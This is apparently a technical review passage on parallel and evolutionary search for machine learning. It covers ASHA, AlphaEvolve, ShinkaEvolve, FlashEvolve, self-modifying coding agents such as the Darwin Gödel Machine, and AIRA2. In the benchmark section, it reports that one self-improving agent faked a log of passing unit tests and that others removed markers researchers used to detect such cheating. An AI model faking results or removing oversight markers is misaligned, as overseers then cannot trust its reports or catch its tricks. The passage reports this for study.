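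1 + 2 + 6 + 18 + 54 = 81 epochs,

the length of a single run. If every stage had to start again from scratch, the sum would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 epochs, about one and a half times as long.

The trouble is that most of the workers have nothing to do. The stages together use

81·1 + 27·2 + 9·6 + 3·18 + 1·54 = 297 worker-epochs

out of the 6,561 available, or less than 5 percent. During the last 54 epochs, one worker trains and 80 wait. Uneven training times make this worse, because *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that synchronous halving must finish every test on a rung before it can promote anything.

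ASHA removes the waiting. A free worker looks for a candidate that ranks in the top third of its rung and has not yet moved up, and trains it to the next rung. If there is none, the worker starts a new random setting at the bottom. A new setting costs one epoch plus the chance of going further, which averages

1 + 2/3 + 6/9 + 18/27 + 54/81 ≈ 3.7 epochs.

In the time of one full run, 81 workers can therefore try roughly 1,800 settings instead of 81. With 243 workers, the search can try about 5,400, but the winner still needs 81 epochs. If scores follow a normal distribution and early rankings are reliable, the best of 5,400 settings is only about 0.3 standard deviations better than the best of 1,800. Using hundreds of workers widens the search, but the benefit grows slowly, as it does with any large generation.

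ASHA's early decisions use few results, so it promotes some candidates that later turn out to be mediocre. *Asynchronous Successive Halving*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, argues that this does little harm, because rankings often stay fairly consistent from rung to rung and the rungs fill up over time. A candidate that just misses the top third has its weights saved and can still move up after weaker candidates join the rung.

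But ASHA may never promote a candidate that starts slowly. A schedule that keeps the learning rate high until the 30th epoch would look worse at epochs 1, 3, 9 and 27 than one that cuts the rate early. ASHA has the same bias towards quick gains as population-based training. A longer first test would reduce this bias, but it would also reduce the number of settings ASHA can try.

Direct comparisons are mixed. *Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, 2018) reports that ASHA slightly outperformed population-based training in experiments run by ASHA's designers. Parker-Holder and colleagues cite earlier tests in which PB2 beat Hyperband, a close relative of ASHA that repeats successive halving, varying the length of the first test. ASHA finds a reusable fixed setting, while population-based training produces one trained network and the schedule that led to it.

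Population-based training is therefore the better choice when the best settings change during training, as in reinforcement learning, or when runs often collapse and need rescuing, provided there are at least about 20 workers or a careful method for choosing settings. ASHA suits searches over hundreds or thousands of fixed options, including network designs and optimizers that cannot inherit another network's weights. But it draws each new candidate at random, so the search builds on earlier results only if another method uses the scores from the lower rungs to propose better candidates.

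## AlphaEvolve: language models that write the variants

One way to propose better candidates is to have a language model write them. The model reads a program that has scored well, together with its scores and notes on the problem, and writes a changed version. The rest of the evolutionary loop stays the same.

Each variant written by a large language model takes far more compute. A single core in AutoML-Zero tested thousands of random variants a second, while one call to the model takes seconds or longer. But a much larger share of the variants help. If one variant in ten is an improvement instead of one in 1,000, the sensible number of parallel tests falls from about a thousand to about ten. Better variants reduce the total number of tests, but adding parallel tests also stops helping sooner, and then only more rounds help.

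### FunSearch: a million samples

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves one short function inside a fixed program. The paper applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a certain grid with no three in a line. The evolved function ranked the points, and the fixed program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line of three. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

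Each prompt contained two earlier programs sorted by score, and the model wrote the next in the series. The population was divided into islands, groups of programs that evolved separately. Periodically, the system erased the worse half of the islands and refilled each with a copy of one of the best programs from the surviving islands.

The results took about a million samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better but slower one. They typically ran 15 copies of the model and used 150 processor cores for testing, so each core had to run about 6,700 tests. That would take less than five days at one minute per test but 93 days at 20 minutes, so a search that needs a million samples is practical only when tests are short.

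### The AlphaEvolve pipeline

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which needs thousands of samples instead of millions and can change hundreds of lines across several functions. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. The program database supplies a parent and several other programs as inspiration. It uses islands, as FunSearch did, and borrows from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate of each of many different kinds.
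2. The prompt sampler combines these programs with their scores and background on the problem. It can also add instructions that a language model wrote, which evolve in a database of their own.
3. A language model writes edits, each of which replaces a block of the parent's code. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many candidates quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributes occasional better ones.
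4. Evaluators run the new program and score it.
5. The database stores the program with its scores.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from Strassen's 1969 algorithm, needs 49. AlphaEvolve turned a standard starting program into the one behind its matrix results in 15 mutations, a short chain for a system that typically uses thousands of samples.

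For many mathematical problems, the candidate is a search program that receives the best solution found so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow model call then starts a large amount of computation, and at 1,000 seconds per test, one worker can still run 86 tests in a row each day. Passing on the best solution saves work, as passing on trained weights does in population-based training. The drawback is also similar, since the final solution often comes from a sequence of specialized programs, some of which are good only at refining an already strong answer.

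### Staged tests and split tests

AlphaEvolve can spend on the order of 100 compute-hours on testing a single candidate. It limits the total with an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which a program reaches the next stage only if it did well in all the earlier ones. Suppose three stages take 1, 10 and 100 hours, and one program in ten passes each of the first two. The average test then costs

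1 + 10/10 + 100/100 = 3 hours

instead of 111, so the same machines can try 37 times as many candidates. But the best candidates still have to go through all 111 hours. As with successive halving, the cascade widens the search without shortening the time to a full score.

Novikov and colleagues warn that long tests delay new generations and limit how many mutations can build on one another. To avoid this, they split each test across many machines. Suppose a test needs 100 compute-hours and 100 machines are available. Testing 100 variants at once, one per machine, takes 100 hours and produces a single generation. If all the machines work on one variant at a time, they also test 100 variants in 100 hours, but each variant can build on the one before. In the model of common improvements, the first plan gains 2.5σ and the second about 40σ.

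Extra workers can therefore allow more serial generations in the same time when a test divides into independent parts, such as runs of the same program from many random starting points. Training a single network is harder to divide, because each step begins with the weights that the previous step produced.

AlphaEvolve's pipeline is also asynchronous. Model calls and tests overlap, and each waits only for the results it needs. The pipeline is designed to evaluate as many ideas as possible within a compute budget, even if individual results take longer.

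### What each part adds

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested it on finding faster matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Every removal made the results significantly worse for the same compute.

The most relevant of these experiments removed evolution, so that the model received the same starting program every time. This amounts to one very large generation, and it performed worse than the full method, which shows that building on earlier results helped. On the matrix problem, results were also worse when the researchers used only a small model, dropped the evolved instructions or let AlphaEvolve change only one function. Removing the background information hurt performance on both problems. These tests did not vary the number of parallel workers.

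In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve with 2 to 20 parallel threads on a problem in analysis. Runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner than runs with two, but they needed more model calls in total, so the speed-up must have been less than tenfold. The measurements were noisy, even though each condition was averaged over 10 to 100 runs.

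On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its price per token was only 1/15 to 1/30 as high, so it cost far less overall. When tests are expensive, the expensive model can be the better value because it needs half as many of them. The cheap model also failed to find the most elaborate constructions on a harder geometric problem. Mixing the two sometimes beat using only expensive models, possibly because the cheap one added variety.

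### ShinkaEvolve: 150 samples

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, tried to reduce the number of samples much further. Their system, from the company Sakana AI, differs from AlphaEvolve mainly in how it avoids wasted tests:

- It favours parents that score well and have few children, so the search doesn't keep returning to one program.
- It compares each new program with earlier ones before running it. If the code is more than 95 percent similar to an existing program by a numerical measure, a language model judges whether the difference matters, and the system discards trivial variants.
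- It learns which of several language models produces the largest improvements over the parent, and calls that model more often.

The searches were small, and most ran one test at a time, so every new proposal could draw on all the earlier results.

| Task | Candidates tested | Tests at once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles into a square | 150 | 5 | Total radius 2.63598, against AlphaEvolve's 2.6358 |
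| Designing an agent for competition mathematics | 75 | 1 | Beat hand-designed agents |
| Improving programs for coding contests | 50 per problem | 1 | Scores about 2.3 percent higher on average |
| Designing a training loss for language models | 30 | 1 | Beat a widely used loss |

On circle packing, always starting from the original program gave the worst results. Always using the best program as the parent worked well early on but soon stalled. Filtering out near-copies helped a lot, while the extra check by a language model added little. Choosing models adaptively worked slightly better than using a fixed mix.

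The figure of 150 samples comes from a circle-packing run whose check tolerated tiny overlaps. Shrinking every circle slightly made the solution exact, but a separate search with the exact check needed more samples. Lange and colleagues also compared their result with AlphaEvolve's published score, so the two systems did not run under matched conditions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that, on equal budgets, CodeEvolve did better than both ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems. The contest programs started from strong solutions and stayed close to them, so their small sample counts may partly reflect a good starting point.

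### Parents that go out of date

When a language model writes the variants in an asynchronous search, both the parent and the prompt can go out of date. ShinkaEvolve normally writes one proposal at a time, using every result available at that moment. Lange and colleagues also tried writing proposals in advance, which raised throughput but left the model without the latest results. Proposals from fast models also reached the front of the queue sooner, much as quickly tested networks reproduce more often. The best balance between throughput and up-to-date parents is still an open question.

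*FlashEvolve* measures this trade-off for prompts and other text that guides AI agents. Its main test case is GEPA, which improves a prompt in repeated steps. Each step runs the current prompt on some examples, has a language model write a better prompt from the results, and scores the new prompt. In the synchronous version, each of these stages must wait for the slowest model response in the previous stage. On an instruction-following benchmark, 49 steps took 50 minutes.

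FlashEvolve assigns a group of workers to each stage and puts a queue between stages, so the model can write the next prompt while one is being tested. It also moves workers to stages that fall behind, because adding workers to every stage mostly lengthens the queues. With 16 workers on one stage and eight on another, the rate of new prompts rose from 7 to 99 a minute, but scoring did not keep up.

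It has three ways to handle an item based on an old version of the pool. It can let the item continue, discard it if it is too far out of date, or ask a language model to compare it with the changes made since, then keep and rewrite whatever is still useful. Rewriting is possible because prompts and programs are readable, unlike a network's weights. On instruction following, the first two policies ended with similar scores, while rewriting did best, reaching 94.3 percent in 30 minutes.

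The next table covers 30-minute runs on one graphics processor. The last three columns show the score improvement as a multiple of GEPA's. Combee is a rival method that keeps the synchronous steps but runs more work in parallel within each one, here in batches of 10 or 40.

| Task | GEPA: prompts per minute | FlashEvolve: prompts per minute | FlashEvolve: improvement | Combee, 10: improvement | Combee, 40: improvement |
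|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.9 | 8.9 | 2.27 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Checking claims | 2.5 | 5.9 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Answering questions from documents | 4.6 | 8.8 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

FlashEvolve produced about three times as many prompts on these tasks, but its scores improved only 1.43 times as fast on average. On the third task it was slower than GEPA over 30 minutes, but it had the highest score in a three-hour run. Combee's larger batches did worse than its smaller ones on every task, and worse than GEPA on two of them, which is consistent with wide generations taking more time than they are worth.

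A new prompt normally has to finish its test before it can become a parent, but an optional feature lets the search build on it sooner if it scores well enough on the first part. That early score may be luck, and if the prompt later fails, the search marks its descendants as out of date. Releasing prompts after a quarter of the test raised the score by about 4.5 points in 30 minutes, but waiting for half of it worked less well.

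These gains depend on having several stages of similar length. If writing a variant takes a minute and testing it takes a day, overlapping the two saves almost no time.

### Searches for learning algorithms

ShinkaEvolve's search for a training loss suggests that a language model may need few tests when each one trains a network. The loss was for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. Training these models needs an extra loss term to stop the router from neglecting some experts. Each test trained a model with 556 million parameters on 2.1 billion tokens. Lange and colleagues report 30 iterations, although their configuration table lists 20.

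The winning loss kept the standard term and added a penalty for any expert that received less than 0.1 percent of the tokens, when an equal share would be 1.6 percent. It still had an advantage on a model with five times as many parameters, trained on 14 times as much text. The larger model had a similar design, so this is only moderate evidence that the loss would help in much longer training runs.

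Several searches in 2026 applied the same approach to reinforcement learning. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to modify algorithms that learn to play games against opponents. The search scored each candidate by how much a perfect opponent could exploit the strategy it learned in each of a set of small proxy games.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolved complete update rules and excluded standard reinforcement learning mechanisms to encourage unfamiliar designs. The resulting algorithms were competitive on several simulated tasks after a separate round of hyperparameter tuning. A search that tunes only at the end may discard a good rule because its initial hyperparameters were poor, but tuning every candidate would multiply the time each test takes.

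*RLDISCOVER* (2026) started from three established algorithms and used staged tests to spend most of its training compute on promising candidates. The evolved versions learned better than all three and succeeded on some tasks where the original had failed. Independent searches found similar mechanisms, which makes it less likely that the mechanisms were products of noisy scores.

### Speeding up Gemini's training

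AlphaEvolve has also shortened the training of the models it relies on. Training Gemini involves very large matrix multiplications, which a low-level program called a kernel divides into smaller tiles. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile sizes, which made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also replaced several months of engineering work with days of automated experiments.

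The search was practical because each test only timed the kernel on real chips, without training Gemini. Changing the tile sizes does not change the mathematical result, so a fast rule could not harm the model's quality. The small training tasks used in the search for Lion offered no such guarantee. Novikov and colleagues held back half of the matrix shapes to check that the rule worked on new ones.

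A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19 percent of its own running time. If that reduces total training time by 1 percent, the kernel accounted for about 5 percent of training, and no improvement to it could save more than that. In a 100-day training run, a 1 percent saving is one day. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. The recovered capacity adds parallel workers, and the faster kernel shortens each test. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate so far and say that incorporating them into the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

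## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own source code, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps every version that still works. The system is smaller than AlphaEvolve, which rewrites other programs.

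The name refers to the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines*. It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most real software, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests and selection.

The agent can change only its scaffold, the code around the language model that contains its prompts, tools and working procedure. The model stays frozen, so no generation has to wait for a training run.

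### One iteration

The first agent had two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other viewed or overwrote whole files. Its test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive of working agents.
2. Have a second model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's log of a failed task and propose one general improvement.
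3. Have the parent make that change in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on ten tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent of the 60 and ranks among the top two, test it on another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it works, however low its score.

An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

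1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half its tasks therefore starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves 20 percent. It loses that advantage after producing about ten working children, so the search keeps returning to weaker agents.

### Two weeks, six generations

The main run produced 80 agents, two at a time, in about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best score rose from 20 to 50 percent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model throughout.

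Each of the two parallel slots produced 40 agents in two weeks (336 hours), so writing and testing one agent took about 8.4 hours on average. That is more than twice the 3.8 hours per candidate in the search for image networks, although nothing here had to be trained. Testing was probably most of the work. One 60-task test cost about $350, and 41 of the 80 agents (51.3 percent) could still edit code, so giving all 41 that test would cost about $14,000.

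No line of descent could have been longer than about 40 agents, but the winning line had only six changes:

1. Reject a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and try again.
2. View selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. Replace one passage of a file instead of overwriting it.
4. Summarize the conversation when it grows too long for the model.
5. Write up to three solutions, test each one and choose the best.
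6. Show the model its earlier attempts and their test results before it tries again.

Six generations take about 50 hours, so the winning agent's lineage accounts for about two of the 14 days. If the search had picked parents uniformly at random from the working agents, its last child would have been about 4.3 generations deep on average. The winner was only slightly deeper than that, so the archive spread the work widely.

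More workers might have made the run much shorter. Eighty agents over six steps is about 13 per step, so 13 workers could have tested each batch at once and finished in about 50 hours. But a search that kept only the best agent from each batch would probably have lost this lineage, because twice an agent in it scored lower than its parent.

Some of the six changes did not depend on one another. The fifth rewrote a loop that the first had added, and the sixth rewrote the fifth. The second and third both changed the file editor, and the fourth mostly changed a separate part of the code. A search that could merge branches, a form of crossover, might have made all six changes in three rounds, but each child in the Darwin Gödel Machine has only one parent.

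### Freezing the editor and removing the archive

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the system, each with 80 agents. They also used a second benchmark, Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. The table gives scores in percent on the tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
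| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 | |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 | |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |

In one version of the experiment, the original agent makes every change. Improvements still accumulate from parent to child, but the agent making the changes never gets better. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the best evidence that earlier generations made later ones more productive.

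Some of those 11 points could have come from more parallel attempts. The frozen editor produced 26 working agents in 80 attempts, compared with 41 for the full method, and would have needed about 126 attempts to match that number. It also cost less, at about $10,000 per run, so it could have made roughly 176 attempts for the price of the full method. Its gains tapered off quickly, however, so the extra attempts might have added little. A comparison at equal cost would settle the question.

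The version without an archive always modified its latest working agent, even if that agent was worse than its parent. Its line of descent could reach 26 generations, more than four times as long as the winner's, but it gained only three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The extra generations helped little because the search could not return to an earlier agent, so one bad change made every later change harder.

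This version dropped both the archive and selection by score, so comparing against it overstates the archive's value. Comparing against a version that always uses the best agent as the parent is fairer, and puts the benefit of keeping weaker agents at about ten points. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, likewise credits some breakthroughs in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, to ancestors that a greedier search might have discarded.

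The gaps between the full method and its reduced versions are probably not just luck. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, far above the score of any reduced version. The SWE-bench evidence is weaker, because a score near 50 percent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

### Judging parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It was 0.44 for SICA, a system in which the best agent so far makes the next change (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

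Their own system pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade. If an agent solves four of ten tasks and its two children solve seven and six of ten, the clade's score is 17 out of 30. The system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around its clade's score and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when the clade has fewer results. The correlation between the clade's score and the best descendant's score was 0.78 when agents with more test results were given more weight, and 0.51 without the weighting. The unweighted figure for the Darwin Gödel Machine was 0.41.

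Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of each clade's potential would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only self-modification uses up the budget, but in practice testing takes much of the time.

The second change is that the Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, mostly to agents that are doing well, and makes a new agent only while the total number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents with an average of 15 results each. The same 800 tests would be enough to score only 13 agents on all 60 tasks.

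Modification and testing also overlap. Each processor either writes a new agent or runs one task, and starts another job as soon as it finishes. A promising child can therefore become a parent after only a few tasks. This creates a form of evaluation-time bias within a single agent's score. Easy tasks tend to finish first, so many new agents solved their first ten tasks and then their success rate dropped. The bias had almost disappeared after 50 results.

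In the comparison below, each method started from the same agent and had 800 tests. The models were newer than in the original experiments.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (percent) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (percent) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | | 20.3 | |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

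The lead in accuracy on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. The savings in time are much clearer, by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. These figures compare reserved processor-hours, including idle time. If every method reserved the same number of processors, the wall-clock savings are the same.

### Successors in 2026

Several newer systems are designed to get more from each test or to avoid some tests. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each change on controlled comparisons instead of a single failed attempt. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the system reached 78.3 percent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3 percent on Polyglot. It used a newer language model than the earlier systems, so these scores do not isolate the search method's contribution.

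*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scores proposed code changes before running them, which could avoid many full tests if the scores predict the results well. Dream-RSI improves its exploration strategy by replaying records of past discoveries, but it leaves the coding agent unchanged, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a problem and can use a new tool without a separate round of selection.

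The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites a later system, Hyperagents, that also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

### What a loop over scaffolds leaves out

The most important part the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves unchanged is its underlying model. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for future work because training a large model takes so much compute. If the loop included training, it would have to wait for each new model to train.

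On SWE-bench Lite, another set of tasks from the same benchmark, changing the model raised the score more than searching over scaffolds did. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's search raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 44.0 to 49.0 percent. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in the finished agent, with no further search, raised it to 57.3 percent.

Better scaffolds and better models can also reinforce each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench with the original scaffold and 59.5 percent with the one the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, however, a scaffold evolved for o3-mini raised the scores of both Claude models by only about one point. A loop that also replaced its model might therefore lose some of its earlier gains each time.

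### How much the score depends on the benchmark

All 60 tasks in the first two stages of the SWE-bench test came from two projects, Django and Sphinx. The model that proposed improvements also received the hidden tests for the tasks it examined. Zhang and colleagues checked the changes by hand and found no hard-coded solutions.

The best agent on Polyglot scored 38.0 percent on the tasks used for selection but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 percent on both. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The remaining gain appears fairly general, since the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot without training on it, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot.

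The agents sometimes found ways around a test. Sakana AI reports that one faked a log of passing unit tests that it had never run. In a separate experiment meant to stop such behaviour, some agents removed the markers that researchers used to detect the cheating. More generations give such tricks more chances to spread, unless the final test is hidden from the loop. AIDE², mentioned in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation.

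### Signs of a plateau

A self-improvement loop could speed up as its agents get better at editing their own code, or slow down as easy improvements run out. The experiments are too short to show which happens, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

There are hints of a ceiling. The Darwin Gödel Machine ended with almost the same score as the best open-source agent verified by the benchmark's organizers, which scored 51.0 percent on the same 200 tasks with the same model. In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. This run gained half as much as the shorter one with ten times as many tests, although it started from a stronger agent and used different tasks.

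Evaluating the agents also became more expensive as they improved. The winning agent may write three solutions to each problem and run a project's tests on all of them, while its ancestor wrote one. Zhang and colleagues confirm that better agents generally cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. If the attempts run one after another, each generation takes longer than the last. Running them in parallel would avoid most of the delay but use more workers for each evaluation.

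## AIRA2 and autoresearch: research agents on one GPU and on many

Experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine don't show whether extra workers or extra time would have helped the system more. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Its system, developed mainly at Meta, is an evolutionary search in which AI agents write machine-learning programs. The researchers ran it on one, two, four and eight GPUs for up to 72 hours.

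### One agent to each GPU

The benchmark, MLE-bench-30, contains 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Five are easy, 20 are of medium difficulty and five are hard. An agent's score is the percentile rank it would have had among the human entries, which is 100·(N − R)/(N − 1) if it ranks R out of N.

AIRA2 uses steady-state evolution, so no GPU waits for another. When one becomes free, a coordinator picks a parent from the population, giving the program ranked r out of n a weight of (n − r + 1)⁵. In a population of 20, the best program becomes the parent about 26 percent of the time and the tenth-best about 1 percent. In 15 percent of cases the coordinator picks two parents, and the agent combines them.

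The agent can examine the data, run small experiments, read error messages and fix its mistakes before it submits a new version. The coordinator then scores the submission. Agents share results only through a central database.

Most tests involve training a model, which can take up to nine hours. At nine hours per run, a line of descent could have only eight members in 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent on one GPU can test 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heavier tasks, or 3 to 60 in 72 hours.

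### Four GPUs, eight GPUs and three days

The table shows the average percentile rank. All rows except the last use the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
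| 8 GPUs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The standard errors are about 3.5 points. Much of that error comes from differences between the competitions, since AIRA2 scored 100 on some and below 10 on others. Every version ran on the same 30 competitions, so the comparisons between versions are probably more precise than the standard errors suggest.

Going from one GPU to four raised the score by 14.4 points at 24 hours and 13.0 at 72, far more than the standard errors could explain. Going from four to eight changed it by +0.6 at 24 hours and −0.5 at 72, which is no measurable gain. Tripling the time from 24 to 72 hours added 6.7 points with one GPU, 5.3 with four and 4.2 with eight. Each of these gains is only one or two standard errors, but each compares the same runs at two times, and all three are positive.

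However, adding GPUs sometimes helped more than adding time. Four GPUs scored 71.2 after one day, while one GPU scored 63.5 after three days. Extra time helped more than extra GPUs only beyond four GPUs.

A better language model helped more than either. AIRA2 scored as high after three hours with Gemini 3.1 Pro as it had after 24 hours with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Some of that gain may come from memorized solutions, because many winning Kaggle solutions are public and may have been in the models' training data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues raise the same concern about their results in general.

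Agents that could debug their own work also had their greatest advantage early, beating a version that wrote each program in a single response by 5.5 points after three hours but by only 2.3 after 72. Further rounds of selection gradually made up for weaker variants.

### Parallel attempts that share nothing

In the version without evolution, eight agents worked in parallel, each starting from scratch after every submission, and the system kept the best of all their programs. This version led the single-GPU run by 13 points after three hours but by only 1.7 after 72, although it had used eight times as much compute. It gained 1.2 points in its last 48 hours.

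The best of many independent draws improves slowly as draws are added, even when the draws differ, and language models tend to repeat themselves. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) examined more than 20 attempts at one research problem, teaching a network new classes of images without making it forget the old ones. Every attempt combined the same two ingredients under a different name. Eight agents that cannot see each other's results may therefore produce far fewer than eight distinct ideas.

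One AIRA2 run shows how agents can benefit from earlier results, even failed ones. The task was to predict magnetic interactions between pairs of atoms. An agent gave the network an extra quantity to learn, and the score got worse. The next agent noticed that training had taken only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and was still improving, so it kept the idea and trained a larger network for longer, which earned a bronze medal. Another agent then added a way of preparing the data from a much weaker program, and the combination went on to earn silver and finally gold.

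### A formula for workers and time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight workers. With N workers running for t hours, the predicted percentile rank is

P = 100·g/(g + 1), where g = α·log(γt + 1)·log(βN + 1),

with α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. The logarithms have to be in base ten to reproduce the measured scores. For eight workers and 24 hours, the two logarithms are 1.807 and 1.600, so g is 2.81 and P is 73.8.

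| Workers | Hours | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 72 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| 4 | 72 | 74.4 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 24 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| 8 | 72 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

The fit is close overall, with an R² of 0.98, but it underestimates the result for four workers and overestimates it for eight. It predicts that going from four workers to eight adds about four points, but the experiment showed no gain.

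The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed budget of C = N·t GPU-hours. Since βN·γt stays constant whatever the split, the product of the two logarithms is largest when βN = γt. The best number of workers is therefore

N = √(γC/β),

and quadrupling the budget doubles both the workers and the hours.

For a budget of 24 GPU-hours, this gives about four workers for six hours, with a predicted score of 61.0. One worker for 24 hours would score 57.4, and eight workers for three hours would score 59.6. For 576 GPU-hours, the budget of the longest eight-GPU runs, it gives 18 workers for 32 hours and a predicted score of 78.5. Eight workers for 72 hours would score 78.0, so the formula predicts that 18 workers would finish 40 hours sooner with no loss in quality.

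The second prediction is unreliable because no run used more than eight workers and the gains had already stopped at four. The formula also has no term for the length of a test. Its predicted score approaches 100 as workers increase, however short the run, so it predicts that a million workers would score 86 in three hours. But if a good program needs nine hours of training, adding workers can't produce one in three hours.

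The constants also depend on the language model. To predict Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β and refitted α and γ on runs with one and two workers. They report a typical error of 3.6 points for eight workers. The refitted formula predicts scores of 62.4 after three hours and 86.9 after 72 hours, but AIRA2 scored 71.7 and 83.1. The stronger model therefore levelled off earlier than the formula predicts.

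### Equal GPU-hours

Given the same 24 GPU-hours of compute, eight GPUs scored 59.9 in three hours and one GPU scored 56.8 in a day. The 3.1-point difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that eight GPUs used their compute better, but it does suggest that splitting the work eight ways didn't lower the score.

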